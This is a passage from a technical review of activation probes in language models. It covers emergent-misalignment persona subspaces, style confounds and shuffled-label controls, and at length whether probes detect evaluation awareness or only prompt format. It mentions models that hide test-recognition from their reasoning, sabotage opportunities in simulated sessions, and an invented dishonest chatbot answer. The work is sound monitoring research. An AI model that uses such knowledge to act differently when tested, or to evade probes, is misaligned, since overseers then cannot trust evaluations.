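Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoids rewriting by keeping the response fixed. The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Nadaf asks whether the fine-tuning draws on a general representation of a bad kind of speaker that the model already had.

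Nadaf has Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answer a question under a neutral system prompt, then runs that answer through the model twice, once after a system prompt that describes a writer who gives "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once after one that describes a careful and helpful writer. A check of the token identifiers confirms that the answer is identical in both passes, so it cannot differ in length, hedging or layout. At each layer, Nadaf averages the activations over the answer's tokens in each pass and subtracts one average from the other.

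There are 12 such pairs in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. Using 24 layers gives 288 difference vectors per domain. Nadaf doesn't average these into one direction but keeps the four directions that account for most of their squared size. Together the four span a subspace, the set of all vectors one can make by mixing them. The overlap between two subspaces with k directions each is

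overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k

where the θs are the angles between the subspaces, paired off from the closest directions to the furthest apart. An overlap of 1 means that the subspaces coincide, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

For comparison, Nadaf built style subspaces from pairs such as formal versus casual or terse versus florid, and topic subspaces from different subject framings. For each kind of contrast, Nadaf also combined the subspaces from the four domains into a shared core of eight directions.

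| Contrast | Overlap between domains | Overlap of its core with the persona core |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.513 | – |
| Style | 0.801 | 0.182 |
| Topic | 0.455 | 0.097 |
| Expected from random subspaces | 0.0008 | 0.0016 |

The persona subspaces from different domains overlap at 0.513, so the description of the speaker has a partly similar effect whether the answer concerns medicine or code. The persona core overlaps the style core at 0.182, so about 82% of it lies outside the style core. Before computing these figures, Nadaf had decided to call persona separate from style only if their overlap was below 0.30 and less than half of persona's overlap across domains, and both conditions held.

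An earlier version used a single formal and casual pair in all four domains. Formal and casual writing differ in much the same way in medicine and in code, so the style subspaces were almost identical and close to one-dimensional. Their very high overlap between domains mostly reflected the reuse of one pair, but because it was higher than the overlap for persona, it made style look like the better candidate for a structure that all domains share. A single pair also represents only one aspect of style. Using 12 pairs for each kind of contrast made the comparison fairer, but style still overlaps between domains more than persona does. Nadaf therefore relies on the overlap between the persona and style cores, which addresses the question directly.

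The persona core's overlap with style, 0.182, is still far above chance. Two random sets of eight directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions have an expected overlap of 8/5,120, or 0.0016. The measured overlap is about 116 times that, so the persona core has a real stylistic component. However, random subspaces are a weak baseline, because activations from real prompts don't spread evenly over all 5,120 dimensions. The topic core, which should have little to do with recklessness, overlaps the persona core at 62 times chance, so the overlap with style is only about twice what an unrelated contrast produces. Persona's overlap between domains, 0.513, is also not much higher than topic's, 0.455.

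The 82% figure also may not apply to a single trait direction, because it is an average over eight. Nadaf notes that only the first one or two of the eight matches between the cores are appreciable. The eight squared cosines add up to 8 × 0.182, or about 1.46. If two of them make up nearly all of that, the larger is at least 0.73, which is a cosine of at least 0.85. So one direction in the persona core probably lies mostly inside the style core, while most of the others barely overlap with it. The average also gives all eight directions equal weight, although in each domain the strongest direction alone accounts for 43% to 50% of the squared size of the persona differences. A difference of means taken from the same data could therefore be much more or much less than 18% style, depending on how closely it aligns with the shared direction.

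Nadaf also tested whether the subspace affects behaviour, using versions of it from three separate layers. After the model was fine-tuned on narrow bad advice, an LLM judge rated 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions as misaligned. Removing the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size gave a rate of 27.5%. When Nadaf added the subspace to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned but still coherent. A subspace made up only of style would be unlikely to do this. But removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so the removal may have taken away the model's ability to play any bad character.

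The subspace has a cosine of 0.565 with the assistant direction that Lu and colleagues describe, so the contrast may be mainly between the default assistant and everyone else. Removing the assistant direction from the subspace first didn't change the result of the fine-tuning experiment. This is good evidence against that explanation, though Lu and colleagues doubt that a single linear direction captures the whole assistant character. All of these measurements come from one post-trained model, so they don't show which stage of training produced the subspace.

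Even with identical answer tokens, the two descriptions are still different texts. Nadaf matched their lengths and recorded the remaining gap, but doesn't claim they match in every respect. More important for style, an activation partly reflects what the model predicts will come next. After a description of a reckless writer, the model may predict blunter wording, fewer caveats and an earlier end to the answer, even while it processes a careful one. Chat models carry a signal about the length of an answer before they write any of it, so such predictions could well show up in the difference between the activations. The neutral answer probably also suits the cautious writer better, in which case the activations on the reckless side partly reflect the mismatch. Generating an answer from each writer, and recording activations on both answers after each description, would balance this mismatch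 across the two sides.

### The same trait under another persona

All four designs usually start from the default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* re-extracts trait vectors after prompting the model to adopt a different persona, and finds that the vectors change materially. The direction for assertiveness, for example, depends on the persona. These changes are consistent across traits and personas, and they coincide with differences in how well the vectors steer and the probes work. A probe built on the default assistant may therefore be least reliable when the model has moved away from that persona, which is when monitoring matters most.

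Such a change could mean that the model represents assertiveness differently for each persona, or that it represents assertiveness the same way but the style gap between the two sides changes. An assertive pirate and a timid one don't differ in length and tone by the same amounts as an assertive consultant and a timid one. A fixed-response design under each persona would help separate these explanations, because its text has no style gap.

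Some directions found with one persona also steer the model under others. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a vector for the model's preference between two tasks, trained only on the default assistant, steered choices under six personas. The chance of choosing a task went from about 5% when steering away from it to about 95% when steering toward it. The paper mentions that the vector may instead track how closely the model follows its persona prompt. Its results on open-ended prompts fit that reading, since the same vector appeared to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian. Successful steering also doesn't show that the direction is the same for every persona, because quite different vectors can steer equally well.

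### A pair rewritten step by step

Suppose a system prompt tells a shop's chatbot that a laptop's battery lasts about four hours in normal use, and a customer asks whether it will last through a ten-hour flight. The invented answers below start with ones the chatbot might write freely, then change one feature at a time.

| Version | Honest answer | Dishonest answer | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answers | Probably not. Battery life depends on how you use it, but: • normal use gives about four hours • dimming the screen may add a little • a seat with a power socket would solve the problem | Yes, it easily lasts the whole flight! | 34 and 7 |
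| Layout matched | Probably not. Battery life depends on how you use it, but normal use gives about four hours. Dimming the screen may add a little, and a seat with a power socket would solve the problem. | Yes, it easily lasts the whole flight! | 35 and 7 |
| Hedging and tone matched | No. Normal use gives about four hours. Dimming the screen adds a little, and a seat with a power socket solves the problem. | Yes. Normal use gives about twelve hours. | 23 and 7 |
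| Length matched | No. Normal use gives about four hours, so it will run out before you land. | Yes. Normal use gives about twelve hours, so it will still work when you land. | 15 and 15 |

Turning the list into prose is the smallest change, since the content stays the same. But many chat models would have written the list, so the activations come from text that the model was unlikely to produce. A direction built on prose may then work less well when it is applied to lists.

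The honest answer becomes somewhat less honest when its hedge is removed to match the lie, because battery life does depend on use and the answer is now more definite than the facts allow. The alternative was to add "probably" to the lie, but a hedged lie commits the speaker to less and is arguably milder.

Shortening the honest answer to match the lie's length removes the advice about the power socket, which was the most useful part of the answer and a natural thing for an honest seller to add. Padding the lie to 23 words would have kept the advice, but it would have required more false claims, and the pair would then have compared one honest answer with several lies.

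The final pair still differs in "yes" and "no", and the honest answer always brings bad news. A second question, whether the customer will need to charge the laptop during the flight, reverses the yes and the no and leaves the rest of each answer unchanged. Changing the battery life in the system prompt to twelve hours balances the bad news, because the same two answers then swap which one is honest. Across both system prompts, the honest and dishonest sets contain the same answers, and only the match between answer and prompt differs. However, the model in this design reads a false answer rather than choosing to give one, so a direction found this way may track the contradiction between answer and prompt instead of dishonesty.

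## Checking a probe's score against surface text

Even a direction from matched contrast pairs needs checking, because a high AUROC doesn't show whether the direction tracks the trait or the style. Researchers can compare the score with those from word counts or length on the same labels, from a direction built on shuffled labels, and from other wordings of the contrast. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) makes all three comparisons for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use.

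### Word counts and length

A surface baseline is a classifier that predicts the same labels as the probe from the text alone. The usual choice is logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count the words in a text and give less weight to words that occur in many texts. A simpler baseline uses only the text's length.

Activations add more for some traits than for others. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.83 from word counts and 0.97 from activations. Word counts score lower because they miss negation and sarcasm. For sycophancy, the gap is much smaller. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), word counts from the responses reached 0.84 to 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.91 to 0.97 for Gemma-3-12B. The activation probe beat them by only 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama and 0.01 to 0.03 for Gemma.

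In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for harmful requests. Probes distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with over 98% accuracy, and classifiers given only words and short word sequences mostly exceeded 95%.

If a surface-text baseline scores high, the test set can't show whether such probes detect anything beyond surface text. Finding out requires examples in which the trait and its usual surface features don't occur together.

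Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o turn harmful requests into harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of them as harmful. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The first result is good evidence that these probes rely heavily on phrasing. The paraphrase result is weaker evidence, because probes trained on one collection of harmful requests also classified most harmful requests from other collections as harmless, so they may simply treat unfamiliar text as harmless. When asked directly, the models classified at least 96% of the original requests correctly, so they could recognize harm even though the probes didn't pick it up.

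A low word-count baseline doesn't rule out that a probe is reading style, because word counts miss layout and much of tone. They also need enough training data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the word-count AUROC for toxicity rose from 0.836 with 500 labels to 0.904 with about 5,000, so training the baseline on too few labels makes the probe look better by comparison. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) adds a stricter check. It removes from the activations whatever length, line counts and a few similar features can predict, then trains the probe. The paper treats any remaining advantage over the text as extra predictive power, not as evidence of a cause, and notes that this kind of correction can't remove all the information about wording.

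Noël computed surface baselines for a test set that several studies of evaluation awareness use. It contains 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, labelled as tests (synthetic multiple-choice questions) or ordinary use (real user requests). Counts of 725 words predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.993, and length alone reached 0.595. Words such as "choice" and "would" pointed to a test, while "write" and "message" pointed to ordinary use. On a set of harmful and harmless instructions used to study refusal, word counts also reached 0.993, and length alone reached 0.799.

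Any direction that tracks the multiple-choice format will therefore score well on this test set, whatever else it represents. Noël's word-count classifier learned from labels in the test set, while the published directions came from other prompts, so the figures don't show that word counts beat activations. But *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) found that probes for this trait respond mostly to format when format and context vary separately.

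### Shuffled labels

A probe can also score well for reasons unrelated to what its labels mean. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) worried that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an earlier language model. For comparison, they used a control task that gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

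A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could have memorized most of the tags. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity, so which layer looked better depended on the measure.

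In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected that such a control task doesn't resemble language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so a probe does best by memorizing each word's tag.

A difference of means has no weights to fit, so memorization is less of a concern, but the researcher still chooses the prompts and how to score the result. Noël therefore kept the prompts and the scoring and shuffled only the labels. For n contrast pairs with activations aᵢ and bᵢ, the shuffled direction is

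d = (s₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + sₙ(aₙ − bₙ)) / n

where each s is +1 or −1 at random. With every s equal to +1, this is the ordinary difference of means.

The published studies that Noël examined score a direction by

score = the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| across the layers

Even a meaningless direction scores above zero on this measure. The absolute value turns an AUROC of 0.4 into a score of 0.1, and the maximum then selects the largest chance deviation across 24 to 36 layers.

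Noël applied the control to four Qwen2.5 models from Manek (2026), *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. The released code includes two prompt formats and doesn't record which one produced the published scores, so Noël compared each model under both. The shuffled directions averaged 70% to 116% of the published scores, and exceeded them only for the 7B model, whose published score of 0.190 was below the shuffled average with both formats. The published score was at least two standard deviations above the shuffled average for one model with one format, and for two different models with the other. For the smallest model, the published score was 0.211, and the shuffled directions averaged 0.148 with one format and 0.206 with the other.

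An arbitrary direction can do this well because the two classes of test prompt differ so much in form. This moves their average activations apart along many directions at once, and a random direction picks up some of the gap. Write δ for the difference between the two class averages and V for the variance within the classes, summed over all dimensions. A random direction then separates the classes by roughly d′ standard deviations, where

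d′² ≈ ‖δ‖² / V

and AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

with Φ the cumulative normal distribution. In Noël's models this predicts an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.25. The observed average was 0.599.

Random directions don't always do so well. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tested six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters on user chats and prompts from an honesty benchmark. Their evaluation-awareness directions exceeded an AUROC of 0.7 at the best layer, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer. Random directions should average about 0.5, since reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.6 into 0.4, but their individual scores also varied little. This is decent evidence that the evaluation-awareness directions pick up more than an arbitrary direction would. The comparison somewhat favors them,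 though, because only their scores were taken at the best layer.

A shuffled direction is also a tougher comparison than a random one. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared both kinds with a direction against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. The random directions were almost at right angles to the real one, and their cosines with it had a standard deviation of 0.014. For the shuffled directions, the standard deviation was 0.577, and a quarter had a cosine above 0.5.

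A direction can fail to beat its shuffled versions because its pairs are very consistent. If every pair has the same difference m, the sum is a multiple of m whatever signs the shuffle assigns. The shuffled direction is then the real one or its reverse, unless the signs cancel exactly. If the score uses an absolute value, the shuffled direction scores exactly as well as the real one, even if the real one represents the trait perfectly. Adding more pairs doesn't help. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the cosines between the shuffled directions and the real one. Consistency between pairs probably explains only a small part of Noël's result on Manek's prompts, where the direction from a single item had a cosine of only 0.138 with the full direction.

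A more basic limit of shuffling is that it can't separate a trait from style. It removes the difference in length or hedging along with the difference in the trait, so a direction that captures only style can easily beat its shuffled versions. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports results with shuffled labels and with word counts for a probe that sorts texts into ten emotions. The probe was 63.6% accurate, and with shuffled labels it fell to 10.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Word counts alone reached 54.6%, so the activations added only nine points.

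### Different wordings of the same contrast

Noël then tested how much the direction depends on the prompts that define it. The test used six introductions that said in different ways that the model was being tested, and six that described ordinary use. Pairing each introduction of the first kind with each of the second gave 36 framings, all with the same task text after the introduction.

Two directions from the same framing, computed on different halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different framings had an average cosine of 0.37. About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the framings, 40% was specific to the test introduction and 32% to the ordinary-use introduction. The common part is the best candidate for a representation of being tested, though it could also reflect a tone shared by the six test introductions.

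Other studies find more agreement between wordings. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth directions from differently worded instructions had high cosines with one another, but mostly low cosines with the direction from prompts without an instruction. Braun's most similar prompt types also agreed more closely, with cosines of at least 0.61. Noël's introductions vary the situation as well as the wording, describing settings as different as a safety test, a leaderboard, a private chat and a coding assistant. A study that only rephrased one situation would probably find less variation.

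The choice of introduction also changed how the score varied with model size. The three framings below use the same test introduction, which tells the model that human supervisors are watching, and differ only in the ordinary-use introduction. The scores are for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the last column gives the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size.

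| Ordinary-use introduction | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service that answers requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across the 36 framings, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94; it was positive in 21 framings and negative in 15. A researcher who used only one framing could have concluded that larger models are more aware of being tested or less aware, depending on the framing.

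Correlations across four models can easily be large by chance. Noël therefore recomputed the trends on separate halves of the test prompts, and the trends from the two halves correlated at 0.874 after a correction for the smaller samples. Each framing's trend is fairly stable for these four models, though it might not hold for others. Two more series, Qwen3 with six sizes and OLMo-2 with four, again gave both positive and negative correlations. The trend was positive for 67% of framings in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2, so the score may tend to rise slightly with size.

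Details that papers often leave out can affect the score as much as the wording does. Noël wrote 12 versions of the scoring procedure that all fit the published description but differed in details such as which layers and tokens they included. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the score, more than any other single source. At one point, changing the line-ending characters in a prompt file reversed the sign of a main result.

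Testing a probe on new wordings can also help to choose a layer. The LessWrong post *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* describes a direction for evaluation awareness in Llama-3.1-8B, built from prompt pairs with matched format. At layer 24, the direction scored about 0.99 on new questions with the original framings but 0.635 on new framings, no better than random directions, prompt length or format alone (about 0.64). At layers 8 and 12, it still scored about 0.9 on the new framings. The direction from layer 24, which had the best ordinary test score, mostly tracked particular phrases in the training prompts.

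### How many prompts a comparison needs

If the score depends on the prompt, an average over several prompts is more reliable. Noël works out how many are needed with generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing that splits the variance in a score according to its sources. For a comparison between models, the reliability is

reliability = M / (M + P/k + I/n + R/(kn))

The terms are:

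- M is the variance between the models themselves, averaged over prompts and test items.
- P is the model-by-prompt variance, which is large when different prompts rank the models differently.
- I is the model-by-item variance, the same thing for test items.
- R is the remaining variance.
- k is the number of prompts, here framings, and n is the number of sets of test items.

A reliability of 1 means the scores reflect only differences between models, and researchers often aim for 0.80. The formula excludes any increase that a prompt causes equally in every model's score, because it doesn't change the ranking.

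As an invented example, let M = 1, P = 2.25, and I = R = 0. With one prompt, the reliability is 1/(1 + 2.25) = 0.31. With nine prompts, it is 1/(1 + 2.25/9) = 1/1.25 = 0.80. Adding test items would not change the reliability here, because P is divided only by the number of prompts.

The real figures were worse. In the four Qwen2.5 models, differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the score, and the reliability with one prompt and one set of items was 0.018. Reliability would rise only to 0.021 with unlimited test items, but to 0.541 with unlimited prompts and the existing items, so a reliable comparison of these models would need more prompts and more items.

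Noël estimates that about nine prompts are enough, assuming the models differ as much as their published scores, which span 0.102. Averaged over all 36 framings, the models' scores span only 0.023. If the true differences are that small, the formula gives roughly 190 prompts, even with unlimited test items. Nine is therefore optimistic for these models, although Noël's estimate for OLMo-2, based on that series' own variances, is ten.

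*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends running a small pilot that varies the prompts, items and repetitions, estimating the variance from each, and then choosing how many of each to use in the full study.

### Published results after these checks

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and reported that evaluation awareness rises with size. They scored each model at its best layer, but taking the maximum over many layers raises a score even when no layer carries a signal. When Noël estimated this effect for each model and subtracted it, the correlation between score and size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561.

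But this was the mildest of the corrections. Noël couldn't test shuffled labels or other wordings on these models, because that would have required the original prompts and new runs of models with up to 70 billion parameters. Chaudhary and colleagues had left the Qwen models out of their main analysis because those models showed an unusual pattern that might have come from seeing test data in training. In Noël's experiment, the smaller Qwen2.5 models outscored the larger ones under exactly half of the framings, so wording could also produce such a pattern.

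Manek tested 11 models and found that AUROC did not rise steadily with model size. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.756 for the smallest model to 0.586 for the largest, and in Qwen2.5 it fluctuated. Manek also reported that the best layer moved from late in small models to early in large ones. But when Noël resampled the test prompts, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the network, and in one case across 83%, because many layers score almost equally well. We therefore can't tell from these data whether the shift Manek reported is real.

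Noël attributes the conflict between the two studies to wording because the 36 framings produce trends in both directions. Wording could explain the conflict, but other explanations are at least as likely. The studies may have used the same prompts, since both describe contrast sets of 203 examples and follow the same earlier method. They also tested mostly different models. Noël also found that two of the released score files store layers and items in the opposite order from the others, and that the sign of one published trend depends on which order is correct.

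Noël's main estimates come from only four Qwen2.5 models, each with at most 7 billion parameters. The model accounted for 0.8% of the variance in that series, 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2, but in all three series it accounted for less than the interaction between model and prompt did. The largest model tested has 32 billion parameters, so it remains unclear whether directions in much larger models depend as heavily on the prompt.

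## Separating evaluation awareness from prompt format

Word counts separate tests from ordinary requests so well because the two usually differ in layout as well as in purpose. Benchmarks, the standard question sets researchers use to compare models, mostly follow fixed templates, while users write however they like. A crossed design separates purpose from layout by using four kinds of prompt: tests and ordinary requests, each in benchmark layout and in free form.

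### The four cells

Devbunova applied this design to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, using these prompts:

| | Evaluation | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark layout | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark items |
| Free form | First lines of dialogues from MuTual | ShareGPT requests as users wrote them |

MMLU and ARC are multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge and school science, and MuTual tests reasoning about dialogues. ShareGPT is a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared. Another chat model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote only the requests that suited one of the three benchmarks.

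The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, against 113 for the chat requests. Devbunova therefore divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and matched each bin with an equal number of chat requests of similar length, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. DeepSeek-V3 also sometimes filled in the answer when it rewrote a prompt. Before Devbunova removed these answers, a probe trained in the usual way classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations. Afterwards the figure rose to 94% to 95%, so the leaked answers had reduced the measured effect.

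The standard probe was a logistic regression on the activation at the prompt's last token, trained on benchmark questions and unaltered chat requests. A second probe was trained on all four cells. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluations at layer 24.

| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | Chat requests | Rewritten chat requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
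| Two cells | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Four cells | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe misclassifies almost everything in the two cells left out of its training, as a detector of benchmark layout would. Other layers give nearly the same figures. Training on all four cells reduces the error to 7.2% on the rewritten requests and to zero on the MuTual lines.

DeepSeek-V3 also rewrote the chat requests in a formal, impersonal tone but kept them free-form, and the standard probe classified almost none of them as evaluations. When the requests had both the formal tone and the benchmark layout, the probe classified 88% to 91% as evaluations, slightly fewer than with the layout alone. The confound was therefore the layout rather than the tone.

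These results weaken earlier evidence from Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025). In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, they used a difference-of-means probe to separate tests from ordinary use in Llama-3.3-70B, with an AUROC of 0.816. Prompt length reached only 0.584 and a count of special characters 0.598, so they concluded that the probe wasn't just relying on surface features. But Noël's word counts separated the same test set almost perfectly, so those two baselines missed most of the surface difference. Nguyen and colleagues also noticed that their probe reacted to real users' mathematics questions that resembled benchmark problems.

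### What the repaired probe may have learned

Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the evaluation context once layout no longer predicts the label. The data allow another explanation, because both ordinary-use cells come from ShareGPT and both evaluation cells come from benchmarks. Suppose again that an activation is a sum of contributions. Let E stand for being a test and F for benchmark layout. B, M and S are whatever is typical of the three benchmarks, of MuTual and of ShareGPT, R is the style that DeepSeek-V3 leaves in its rewrites, and c is everything else:

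benchmark questions = c + E + F + B

MuTual lines = c + E + M

chat requests = c + S

rewritten chat requests = c + F + S + R

The usual two-cell difference is E + F + B − S. Averaging the two evaluation cells and subtracting the average of the two ordinary-use cells gives

E + (B + M)/2 − S − R/2

F cancels, but the terms for the sources and the rewriter's style remain, so this direction could separate the cells even if E were zero. A logistic probe weights the terms differently, but it can use any of them.

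Length may also be a cue again, because the length matching covered only the two cells of the standard contrast. The MuTual lines are shorter than the chat requests, and the benchmark questions are slightly shorter than the rewritten requests, so the evaluation prompts tend to be shorter in both layouts.

These prompts do contain source-specific cues. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, ran the prompts through Gemma-3-1B-Instruct and found a sparse autoencoder feature whose activation averaged 12.3 on the benchmark questions but 1.7 on the rewritten requests, which have the same layout. The feature is associated with words for "statement", so it probably responds to a phrase typical of the benchmarks.

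The perfect score on MuTual is suspicious because the first line of a dialogue, without the question that follows it, gives a model little reason to suspect a test. Devbunova tested the second probe on a held-out 20% of the prompts, but these came from the same sources as the training prompts, so a probe that had learned to recognize MuTual would also do well on them.

Another of Devbunova's experiments comes closer to a fair test. Both probes scored 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for safety testing, and classified none of them as evaluations. Devbunova takes this as a warning against using the probes as general safety monitors. But these are also free-form test prompts from new sources, and the repaired probe went from 100% on MuTual to 0% on them. This would be expected if the probe had learned to recognize the sources. Alternatively, Llama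 may not represent a bare harmful request as a test, in which case 0% is correct.

### A held-out design

A better test would use only new sources and reverse the usual link between source and purpose:

| New prompt | Correct label | Label from the source | Label from the layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam question that a user pasted in with its options | Ordinary use | Evaluation | Evaluation |
| Exam question that a user retold casually | Ordinary use | Evaluation | Ordinary use |
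| User's request that a benchmark reuses word for word | Evaluation | Ordinary use | Ordinary use |
| User's request that a benchmark turned into multiple choice | Evaluation | Ordinary use | Evaluation |

A probe that relies on source gets all four cells wrong, and one that relies on layout gets two right. Prompt lengths should match across the cells, and the same model should rewrite every prompt so that a probe can't use writing style to tell the cells apart.

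As the third row shows, a request that a benchmark copies word for word contains no sign of a test, so the prompt needs some other cue, such as a system prompt. That cue should come in several wordings, some of them held out, because the wording of the contrast can determine whether awareness appears to rise or fall with model size.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) held the task fixed while changing the environment. They took logs of UK AI Security Institute staff using Claude Code, a coding assistant, had a language model summarize each task, and ran the same tasks in a simulated environment. When they showed models a real and a simulated session and asked which was the evaluation, most did worse than chance and the best was right 62% of the time. Models more easily picked out sessions from the same simulator that gave them a chance to sabotage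 safety research. The nature of the task therefore made an evaluation easier to recognize than the simulated environment did.

A probe would probably do badly on the matched sessions too, and arguably it should. If a model can't tell which of two matched sessions is the test, there is little evaluation awareness for the probe to detect. Labeling the sessions by where their prompts came from would then misrepresent what the model is aware of.

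### Labelling what the model recognized

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to directly label a model's recognition that it is being tested. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that put the symbol § in an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training made the model stop discussing tests in its reasoning but keep using the symbol. When a system prompt identified it as one of these models, it used the symbol on 99.7% of MMLU questions, 14.8% of real user requests from the WildChat collection and 5.0% of HarmBench requests. Telling it that it was being evaluated raised the HarmBench rate to 94.3%, and telling it that it wasn't lowered the rate to below 1% on every dataset.

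Without such a statement, the symbol mostly followed the look of the prompt. It appeared more often where the original model's output had noted that a prompt resembled a test question (a rank correlation of 0.42), but not where the output had expressed suspicion that someone was evaluating the model's behaviour (−0.09). For this model, format is both a confound and a real cue to being tested, so removing everything related to format from a direction would also remove part of the awareness.

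The symbol also allows comparisons between prompts within one dataset, where broad differences between sources can't help a probe. Donnelly and colleagues tested a direction derived from matched prompt pairs that contrast a real user with an AI evaluator. On WildChat, just before the model began to reason, this direction predicted the symbol with an AUROC of only 0.477. It reached 0.931 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the first word of the prompt alone gave 0.973 there. The best probe, trained on cases in which the original model had mentioned a test, scored 0.794 on WildChat but had a median of only 0.661 across four datasets.

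Heidari and colleagues took their matched pairs from the same earlier work, and their directions did separate WildChat from an honesty benchmark. They acknowledge that the two test sets differ in topic, style and length, but consider the directions unlikely to reflect these differences because the pairs match in all three. Matching the pairs keeps style differences from shaping the directions when they are built, but the directions could still respond to format in the test sets if the model represents "this is a test" and "this looks like a test" in overlapping ways. The two studies suggest that such directions separate datasets better than they detect whether a model recognizes a test, though the studies used different models and chose layers differently.

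The symbol isn't a perfect label either. The training that suppressed talk of tests used benchmark prompts on which the model had produced the symbol and WildChat prompts on which it hadn't. This may have taught the model to associate the symbol with benchmark-style text. Donnelly and colleagues also built their probes on the original model, and the probes may have lost some of the signal when applied to the retrained one.

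### One ability or several

Nayan and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in 37 open models, partly by asking them whether chat transcripts came from tests. The best AUROC was 0.714, against 0.819 for human annotators. On Devbunova's four-cell prompts the best was 0.622, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.644 to 0.491. It identified over 90% of the real benchmark questions as tests but got almost all the rewritten chat requests wrong, so its own answers failed in the same way as the standard probe. Part of the fall may come from the labels, since a model is marked wrong if it sensibly takes a MuTual line for ordinary conversation.

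Nayan and colleagues also tested difference-of-means directions on these prompts in ten Gemma models. The best layers reached AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75, but the researchers chose those layers by their scores on the same prompts. The average AUROC over all layers and models was 0.51.

Nayan and colleagues conclude that models have an internal signal for evaluation that doesn't depend on format. In Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a logistic probe trained on Noël's test set kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 after changes to the prompts that cut the accuracy of the model's own answers from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. A difference-of-means probe stayed near chance. But the changes added the same instructions to every prompt, such as a request for a particular output format or a notice that the assistant was undergoing testing. The tests were still multiple-choice questions and the ordinary requests were still free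 text, so a probe that detected only layout would also have kept a high AUROC.

The title's claim rests on correlations between six measures. Only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated. Models that were better at recognizing test transcripts changed their behaviour less when a harmful request was reframed (−0.79), and model size didn't explain this. Recognition of transcripts was not significantly correlated with the four-cell score (−0.18) or the probe score (−0.11). Nayan and colleagues distinguish at least three loosely connected things: an internal signal, a tendency to spot tests that depends mostly on format, and how easily rewording changes that tendency. But noisy scores also correlate weakly when they measure the same ability, so the result is good evidence that one score can't stand in for another, and weaker evidence that there are three separate abilities.

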